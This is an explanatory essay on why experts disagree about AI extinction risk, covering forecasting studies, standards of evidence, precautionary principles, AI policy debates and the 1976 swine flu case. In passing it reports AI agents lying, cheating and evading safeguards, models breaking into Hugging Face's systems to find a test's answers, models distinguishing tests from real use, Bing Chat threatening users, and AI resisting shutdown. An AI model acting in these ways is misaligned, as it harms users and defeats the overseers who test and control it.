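Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments about AI, while others suspected that the experts had spent too long talking to people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023, FRI tested both ideas with an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents show that they can state each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change each side's view.

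Scientists generally use adversarial collaboration to design an experiment together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration and thought the results were better. They rarely abandoned their original theories, though many came to understand the problem in more detail. People don't change their minds much, one said: "They just open them a little wider." All 29 had finished or nearly finished their projects, so the study leaves out collaborations that broke down. They also had results to look at, which the AI disputants lacked. People arguing about extinction by 2100 can agree only on which nearer events would be informative.

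Rosenberg and colleagues (*Risk Analysis*, 2025) recruited 22 people. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism community recommended them as people who could put the case clearly. Because both groups were hand-picked advocates, their medians are not estimates of what AI researchers or forecasters in general believe.

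The sceptics began by reading material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had suggested. Most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from the foundation, the AI company DeepMind and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

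The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the world population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

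The concerned group's median odds fell from about 333 times the sceptics' to about 208 times. Even this drop overstates the effect of the discussions, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how politicians and the public had responded to AI after GPT-4's release that spring. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

The strict definition of catastrophe was not the main obstacle to agreement either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still far apart, at 1% and 32%.

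### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The first was that the groups had misunderstood each other. At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theory should not count for much without real examples. The concerned participants gave almost exactly the same arguments when they described the sceptics' case.

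The sceptics were nearly as good at stating the concerned group's case, which was that progress is fast, that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI pursue the goals people intend, and that competition discourages caution. They also listed instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One concerned participant responded to the sceptics' argument about many steps by saying that survival also needs many things to go right. The two groups knew the same arguments but disagreed about which outcome should be the default.

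Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the explanation. "Moderate" seems fair, because it is easier to list an opponent's arguments than to see why she finds them convincing, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

The groups might instead have expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should have been able to find a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger dispute. Participants and organisers proposed about 250. The organisers turned the best of them into 33 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these, and about an hour on each of four questions. Nearly all the questions concerned events before 2030.

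A good crux needs two properties. Its answer must be uncertain, and it must make a difference. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these in a score called the value of information. Let *U* be an AI catastrophe by 2100 and *C* a "yes" to the crux question. The score is

VOI = P(*C*) × D(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*))

where D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). D measures how much a forecaster gains in accuracy by moving from an old probability *p* to a new probability *q*, if *q* is the right one. It is zero when the answer changes nothing.

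Suppose Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI systems will show by 2030 that they can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. If they do, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if they don't, it will fall to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the question of whether AI systems will show this ability scores 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score about 0.217, so the question gives her about 2% as much information as certainty would, roughly the same as the concerned group's best questions.

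A companion score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer to a question. One of the best questions by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median pair of opponents would expect the answer to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

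The table shows this question and four others. Each figure is a separate median. The starting estimates were 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned) | Chance it happens (sceptics) | Catastrophe estimate if it does (concerned) | Catastrophe estimate if it does (sceptics) |
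|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |

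A positive finding from the testers would multiply the sceptics' estimate by ten, but the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely. The concerned group would learn more from a negative finding, because it would mean years of progress had passed without these abilities appearing. The group gave a negative finding a 75% chance, but such a finding would lower its median estimate only from 25% to about 23%.

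The sceptics' low estimates also limited how far they could expect any question to move them. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she may hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%. So a small expected shift doesn't mean that the sceptics were closed to evidence.

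For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would raise their estimate if superforecasters did, but would not respond if alignment researchers changed theirs. This may be deference, though Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants assumed someone they trusted would change their mind only if surprising evidence had appeared. Some commonly discussed questions had no informational value for the median person in either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the US government would require tests before AI systems are released.

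These scores come from only eleven people on each side, and some of the judgements were very quick. Participants twice considered a scenario in which AI kills people in two incidents, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe after such incidents was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the longer one. Such incidents might show that AI is dangerous or might frighten governments into controlling it, and the group doesn't seem to have settled on which effect would be larger. Rosenberg and colleagues also did not ask what would happen if several cruxes resolved together, so a run of surprises could close more of the gap than their figures for single questions suggest.

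### Closer agreement over a thousand years

Expectations about the more distant future explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

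The groups' estimates were closest for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of them, and the concerned group 40%. Many sceptics found even their estimates for this century worryingly high, and one thought the policy should be the same whether the chance of mass death was 1% or 25%.

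This question covered a longer period than the original one and also counted outcomes far milder than extinction. Two people could both say 35% while one was thinking of a world with many people living in misery and the other of human extinction. The participants also still disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond, so the dispute was not only about timing.

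Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of this to differences in outlook that go beyond AI. Besides choosing different historical comparisons, the groups disagreed about how much to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. For example, both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5% chance, but such a solution would almost remove the concerned group's fear and would not change the sceptics' view. The sceptics had given little weight to the theory that made alignment look so hard, so a theoretical solution could not reassure them much.

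### Newer panels and larger samples

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts in repeated waves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was whether AI would, by the end of 2050, cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, slightly higher than the median expert's 62%, while the public said 35%.

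The experts' estimates of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity depended heavily on how fast AI progresses. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI-related catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
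| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Some people who appear to disagree about danger may therefore be imagining different rates of progress. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the pace of progress changes the experts' estimate for 2100 by a factor of five, while the two groups in 2023 differed by a factor of 32 on whether AI would kill most of humanity. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a much larger one, which is again a question about how well society would respond.

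*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again. This is meant to remove disagreements that come from misread definitions or overlooked arguments, without letting the most senior person dominate. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

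Most experts expected substantial harm, but they differed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. The organisers found more disagreement on subjects with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing unintended goals, than on subjects like cybercrime, where past losses give some guidance. Despite these disagreements, the experts reached consensus for most risks that the developers of general-purpose AI bore a high or primary responsibility for dealing with them.

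The experts' average estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations take no new measures. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it reached one million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions. A $100 billion cyberattack would meet that threshold, but it would be one of the smaller harms in FRI's panel. The organisers acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and each person rated only risks in their own specialities, where concern may be highest. The organisers suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve the disagreements that remained after the Delphi rounds, though the 2023 results give little reason to expect that it would.

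### What the disagreement consists of

Another approach is to study the arguments people make in public. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many prominent AI researchers and executives have appeared. The models broke each guest's argument into five types of premise: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, over 9,000 pairs, and looked for premises that could not both be true. They separated root conflicts from conflicts that would disappear if a root conflict were settled.

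| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers spent much of their time on facts but disagreed mainly about causes and what will happen. Koçak and colleagues illustrate this with LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the risk are about as far apart as possible. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and thinks many good AI systems could restrain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and believes there would be no second chance after a failure. Much of their dispute is about whether precautions would work, though both men express it as a view about how likely the catastrophe is.

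The pattern was different when guests discussed AI companions. Conflicts over values and definitions were more common than their share of the premises would predict, although the sample was too small to be sure. This is some evidence that the method can detect conflicts over values, but speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer many of them. The method also has no obvious way to classify disagreement about how far to trust a long theoretical argument, which mattered a good deal in 2023, because that is a judgement about the whole argument and not about one of its premises. Podcast guests are also selected for being confident public speakers, so they may differ from other experts in what they argue about.

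Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute over existential risk as one between design and emergence. Optimists see AI as an artefact that will have only the drives its makers give it, while pessimists see it as a process that may produce abilities and goals nobody intended. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 replies. The answers formed two clusters along similar lines. People in one tended to believe that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that humans can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

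Overall, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. Some respondents must have held both views, which are compatible if the risk is real but smaller than its best-known advocates claim. Only 10% of those surveyed responded, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. He recommends that advocates of AI safety start by explaining the basic concepts. This could help with researchers who are new to the arguments. It is unlikely to do much to persuade people like the sceptics of 2023, who spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain instrumental convergence to others, but raised their median estimate by only 0.02 percentage points.

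## How much evidence should be required before acting

People who cannot agree on the odds of a threat can still ask how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts on it. Any standard will allow some mistakes. A stricter standard reduces false alarms, which waste money, restrict freedom and prevent useful inventions, but it also makes people more likely to miss real dangers.

### What each mistake costs

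In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. An inspector needs far more confidence to declare a drug free of a lethal amount of poison than to declare a batch of belt buckles free of defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question in that form. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

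A short calculation shows how the costs set the standard. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a threat that turns out not to be real, and *M* the net loss from failing to act on one that is. Acting is the better bet when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing the danger is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1%. For a precaution that costs *C* whether or not the threat is real, *F* is *C* and *M* is *r* × *L* − *C*, so the threshold is *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*), the break-even probability. Each precaution therefore has its own threshold. Evidence too weak to justify banning mirror chemistry may be enough to justify recording who buys mirror DNA.

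Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found the same trade-off within research. Her example was dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants that toxicologists test on rats. If toxicologists set a lax standard for calling a difference in cancer rates significant, they will blame dioxins for some tumours that arose by chance, and industry will pay for unnecessary regulation. A strict standard will cause them to miss real effects, which will harm public health. The trade-off also arises when pathologists decide whether a slide shows a tumour. They have evaluated the same rat liver slides from a 1978 Dow Chemical study at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 a panel of seven resorted to majority votes, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the new count.

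Only a better test reduces both false positives and false negatives. Toxicologists can improve a test by using more rats, although Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of 200. Nobody can enlarge the sample for existential threats, so the choice between the two errors matters more.

Some philosophers object that scientists should just report a probability and let politicians weigh the costs. Rudner replied that stating a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which again requires a decision about how sure to be. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele (2012) agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. For instance, an adviser who must call a risk "low" or "moderate" has to decide where one label ends and the other begins, and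 a minister may act on the label alone.

### The case against extinction probabilities

A threshold for *p* is useful only if we can tell whether *p* exceeds it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that no one can do this for extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the political principle that a government owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom, and should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So if a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly because of a probability estimate, someone must be able to explain where the estimate came from.

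They argue that past cases cannot supply the explanation. Choosing a different comparison class might change an insurer's estimate of a driver's risk by 20%, which is tolerable. The classes people have proposed for AI, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, provide no evidence about how likely people are to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Technological progress and government don't follow known equations as impacts do. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the brain, but such estimates depend on shaky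 assumptions and don't address loss of control.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call guesswork. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. Their written reasons contained no quantitative models of how a powerful AI would lead to disaster.

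A good track record doesn't help much either, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes people who exaggerate the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that if the two answered different questions, drawn from a typical mix, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event less likely than 1%. A tournament devoted to rare events could therefore expose a forecaster who never goes below 1%, but distinguishing one in a thousand from one in a million would take far more questions.

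Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. One common scoring rule infinitely penalises anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to err upwards. They accept that other pressures may push estimates down, but set these aside because they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. This is the kind of judgement Rudner described, about which mistake is worse.

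Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against a policy that depends on the difference between 0.01% and 1%, but weaker against restrictions in general. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but a reader commented on the essay that this prediction is as hard to support as the ones they reject. Another reader pointed out that nobody can say what the risk from AI would be without precautions, since companies try to make AI controllable just to have a good product, which makes *p* hard even to define. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, by choosing policies that suit a wide range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

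### Slow science and a fast technology

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, is far more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but she has more sympathy for their essay than most people who share her fears do. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science with a court. Judges exclude rumours about a defendant even when the rumours are informative, and scientists likewise refuse to rely on arguments that might rightly persuade a careful individual. This lets scientists build up facts that people can accept whatever their priors. She expects that if governments loosened the link between policy and science, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful rules for AI.

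Waiting for strong evidence delays action. In 1896, the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet. By Cotra's count, about 80 years passed before anything like a scientific consensus emerged, and 94 before the first assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Arrhenius's case shows that a speculative argument can be right, but people remember him because he was right, and they have forgotten many speculations of the time that came to nothing. He also expected a warmer climate to be pleasant, so even a government that trusted him completely would have had no reason to limit coal burning.

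Researchers may not have 80 years to gather evidence about AI. A randomised trial by METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. Within a year, the method had stopped working. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to risk having to do their usual tasks without AI.

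Cotra thinks the cautious norms she defends could be fatal in this case, but she does not propose abandoning them. She hopes researchers can reach a consensus strong enough to support technical standards in time, because each new generation of AI gives them more to study. People have already seen AI agents lie, cheat and evade safeguards, which was once only speculation. Her hope is reasonable for dangers that appear gradually, but less so for a danger that would appear only in systems more capable than any researchers can test.

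### Precautionary principles

Lawmakers have tried to settle the standard of proof in advance by adopting a precautionary principle. Under the weak version, which governments endorsed in similar wording at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. This is compatible with almost any break-even probability. The strong version forbids an activity until those who want to proceed fully understand its possible harms. It puts the burden of proof on them and requires hardly any evidence of danger to stop them.

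The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. A ban on mirror chemistry, for instance, could deprive patients of new drugs, and nobody fully understands that harm either. He argues that the principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower rule based on maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner limited its use to decisions that meet certain conditions, and he added the requirement that the outcomes be realistic. The table applies his conditions to two proposals.

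| Condition | Ban on building mirror bacteria | Pause in developing advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Holds | Holds |
| People care little about the gains they give up | Probably holds, since chemists can make mirror drugs without a living mirror cell | Doubtful, since many people expect large benefits |
| The rejected options could end unacceptably | Holds, if Glass is right that no countermeasure is strong enough | Holds, but a pause might end badly too |
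| The feared outcome is realistic | Ellington doubts it | LeCun denies it |

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the probabilities are worthless, Gardiner's first condition holds for AI. That would remove one objection to worst-case reasoning, although they oppose the restrictions that such reasoning might support.

For mirror bacteria, the rule supports a narrow ban on building the organism but not a broad ban on mirror chemistry, which would mean giving up the drugs. Sunstein's objection still has some force, because at worst a ban could lead to someone building the organism in secret when nobody else has studied defences. But that seems less realistic than an accident in an open research programme while a complete mirror microbe remains so distant and costly.

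The AI case is much less clear because if only careful developers paused, careless ones might take the lead, and that could also end in catastrophe. For someone who finds both disasters realistic, neither option has a tolerable worst outcome, and maximin cannot choose between the options. People would then have to compare probabilities, even if their estimates were poor.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a general rule for precaution can exist. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for attending to the worst case. The first is that people lack precise probabilities and should assume unfavourable ones. The second is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Better evidence would weaken only the first reason. The philosopher Martin Peterson proved that strictly preferring the option less likely to bring disaster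 conflicts with other requirements that many people consider reasonable, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his results to cases without probabilities. *There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's rule more directly, arguing that no single formula can capture the varied ways people take care. The four conditions are probably more useful as questions to ask about a proposal than as a test that decides whether to act on it.

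### Pascal's mugging

The requirement of realism excludes invented threats, which could otherwise dominate any calculation that multiplies a probability by a loss. Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story about the philosopher Blaise Pascal. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger asks how unlikely the promise is, then names a reward large enough to make paying worthwhile even at that probability. The same reasoning applies to threats. If someone warns of a disaster that will destroy 10²⁰ lives unless a government pays, a probability of one in a trillion still gives an expected loss of 100 million lives.

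All the replies have drawbacks. One is to cap how much any outcome can matter, so the mugger cannot keep raising the stakes. But near the cap, extra deaths hardly count, and someone with a low cap would see little difference between a disaster that kills most people and one that also prevents every future generation.

Another approach is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. Whether a risk falls below the cut-off then depends on the period considered. With a cut-off of one in a million, a government would ignore the chance of a large asteroid strike in any given year, which is one in 10 million, yet conclude that it should prepare for a strike this century, because that chance is one in 100,000.

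Robin Hanson has suggested that a claim to control the fate of many people should get a lower prior probability the more people it involves, because few people can ever be in such a position. This removes the reason to pay Pascal's mugger, whose promises become less believable as fast as they grow. But an astronomer who spotted an asteroid heading for Earth would also need billions of times more evidence than usual before believing that her warning could save everyone.

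A simpler reply, like the one about dropping a pencil, is that an invented threat has an equally plausible opposite, since the mugger might instead punish people who pay. This reply works only when there is no reason to think one possibility is more likely than the other, so people still have to judge when an argument is good enough to provide such a reason. Biologists can describe how mirror bacteria might do harm, whereas the mugger doesn't explain his powers.

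Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related worry that even a 1% chance of catastrophe from AI, multiplied by billions of lives, would seem to justify stopping AI development. But the mugger's argument relies on a probability far smaller than 1%. Households insure against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening. Even the sceptics' 0.1% comes to eight million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, without counting future generations. The size of the stakes does not make these figures Pascalian, so someone who doubts them should challenge the evidence for them. The comparison with the mugger fits better when a campaigner defends a measure that would lower the risk by perhaps one in a trillion and relies on vast numbers of future people to justify it.

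### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting "highly committal policy". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that such a standard can prevent the evidence from appearing.

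One reason not to wait for strong evidence is that companies hold much of it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise firms not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. Evidence can also look reassuring until just before a disaster, as it did after the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches. Industries have also exploited demands for proof in the past. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence.

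The tobacco case shows that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not how often it is one. Casper and colleagues' other examples, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, all proved to be real problems. A list of false alarms would make waiting look wiser. Casper and colleagues also criticise five of Bommasani's co-authors for not disclosing ties to AI businesses. Readers should know about such ties, but they don't make the co-authors' argument wrong.

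Casper and colleagues mainly propose applying different standards of evidence to different kinds of rules. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Thin evidence may be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce information. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registering the largest systems, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

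By the inequality, a measure that takes little effort has a low break-even probability. Registering a system takes some paperwork, but an independent risk assessment takes skilled staff and time, and it adds little if the tests cannot detect the danger. Such rules could lead to stricter ones, as some fear, but Casper and colleagues point out that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

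By July 2025 the two sides had moved closer. Bommasani and a larger group acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used uncertainty to block action. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harms after it, require companies to disclose more about safety, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also noted that fields accept different kinds of evidence. Health officials generally want trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also use theory and forecasts. The group still wanted regulators to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. That test is sensible when the concern is AI helping someone make a weapon, but it is harder to apply to loss of control, because no existing tool provides a baseline.

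The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the choice between acting too early and waiting too long the "evidence dilemma". Published in February, it covers research up to December 2025 and concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control. It also warns that AI models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities might go unnoticed.

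Seven months later the evidence had changed. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository for AI models, to look for the test's answers. A United Nations scientific panel that Yoshua Bengio co-chairs concluded that the conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that September urged governments to act now.

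The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can pursue unintended goals on real networks, but weaker evidence about extinction, because people stopped the intrusion. The panel defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, while the February report defined it as people having no clear path to regaining control. An event can meet the panel's definition without meeting the report's, so disagreement about how much the summer changed may partly come from using different definitions.

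### When to wait and when to decline

Waiting can be the best choice even when acting at once would be better than never acting. Suppose a threat has a 0.5% chance of being real and, if real, would cause a loss of 100,000 units. A ban costing 100 units would halve the chance of that loss. Banning now has an expected benefit of 250, or 150 after subtracting the cost. Suppose also that a free two-year study could settle whether the threat is real. If disaster cannot strike in the meantime, waiting is worth almost 250, because society pays for the ban only if the threat is real. Waiting remains better unless more than about 40% of the danger falls within those two years.

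Real studies are rarely so conclusive, and some steps are hard to undo, such as publishing instructions for making a pathogen. The example still shows that parties considering a delay should ask how much they expect to learn and how much of the danger would arrive first. A living mirror cell is a long way off, which favours further study before a broad ban on mirror chemistry. For advanced AI, the answers will depend on how fast people expect progress to be.

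Sometimes the right decision is to decline a precaution. CERN had good reason to run its collider, given the independent arguments for its safety. A government has no reason to pay for preventing a supervolcanic eruption while nobody knows how to do it. Even someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% should reject a measure that would make it more likely. A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.1% and turns down a precaution with a break-even probability of 1% is being consistent rather than reckless. If she states both numbers, her opponents can see whether to argue with her about the threat, the cost or the precaution's effect.

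## Why it is hard to know whether a precaution works

The effect of a precaution, *r* in the inequality, can be even less certain than the probability of the threat. Doctors learn how well a measles vaccine works by comparing people who received it with people who didn't. Nobody can compare worlds that banned mirror bacteria with worlds that allowed them, or see how a precaution performs in an event that has never happened.

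People learn little about a precaution by waiting to see what happens. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening this decade if nobody takes a precaution. The chance of a decade without the disaster is 100% if the precaution is perfect and 95% if it is useless. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, so a decade without the disaster should barely change anyone's opinion of the precaution. Supporters can say it worked, and opponents can say there was never any danger.

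Whether a precaution helps also depends on how the disaster would come about. Research on a dangerous virus might produce a vaccine before a natural outbreak, but if an outbreak is more likely to come from a laboratory accident, the same research could cause it.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, began falling ill with influenza. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and three others had caught swine flu. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what the government did next from files and interviews.

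Officials had several reasons to worry. The virus had apparently passed from person to person, and blood tests suggested that it had infected as many as 500 recruits. Almost nobody under 50 would have antibodies. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed some 20 million people, and many of them expected a new pandemic about once a decade. But by March, investigators had found only 13 sick men and one death, all at Fort Dix, and no human spread anywhere else in the world.

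On 10 March, the CDC's vaccine advisers met to discuss what to do. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, and few expected a severe one, but they did not tell each other their figures. The table shows how people described the danger over the next two weeks.

| Date in March | Who | Description of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most of the advisers, privately | 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic |
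| 13 | David Sencer, director of the CDC, in a memo | "Strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 | A senior health official, asked for the probability by David Mathews, the health secretary | "Unknown" |
| 15 | Mathews, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 24 | President Gerald Ford, to the public | "Very real possibility" of an epidemic |

The chance that the virus would spread became confused with the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a 2% chance of spreading combined with a 2% chance of being that deadly gives a very small chance of both, 1 in 2,500.

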